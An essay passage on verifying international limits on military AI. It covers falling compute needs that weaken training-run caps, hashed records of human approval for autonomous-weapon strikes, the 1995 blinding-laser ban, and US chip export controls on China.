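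The sceptic can answer that training needs less and less computing power. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that continued for three years, the run that needed 32,000 chips would need about 1,400, and a state could hide it in a fairly ordinary data centre. A limit on computing power would therefore have to fall over time. Even then, it would be better at slowing the most advanced projects, which combine the best methods with the most chips, than at stopping a weaker state from reaching a level those projects had already passed.

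Inspections can't find an autonomous program before an army uses it, but they could help afterwards. Gubrud and Altmann suggested in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) that armies record the evidence behind each attack and the human decision to carry it out. The army would keep the record secret but give an international body a short code calculated from it. If somebody later questioned the attack, the army would produce the record, and the international body could use the code to check whether anyone had altered it.

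A record that an officer approved an attack doesn't prove that he thought about it, but the time of each approval would help investigators judge whether he did. If he approved 200 attacks in an hour, he spent an average of 18 seconds on each. A state that expected to win a war could still break the rule, because it would have little fear of investigators. The records would be most useful to a government that wants to keep the rule and needs to show its rivals and its own public that it does.

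Some promises hold without inspections. In 1995 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, and armies, which had little need for these weapons, have largely avoided them. Autonomous weapons are more tempting because they can act faster than a person and keep working when the enemy jams their radio links. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI for this speed. Promises without inspections are therefore likely to be weakest for the weapons that worry people most.

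The limit on large training runs looks more promising, but it may not stay verifiable for long. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, so it is still possible to estimate how many each country has. The United States tightened its restrictions on 16 November to cover chips that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. Bessent says China is ordering few of the American chips it may still buy because it is trying to build its own, though he thinks it is many years behind. If China succeeds, its chips will be much harder for outsiders to count. The restrictions may help to preserve the American lead, but they also give China another reason to build an industry that foreign inspectors can't see. An agreement between the two governments to declare their chips would be easier to reach before that happens.
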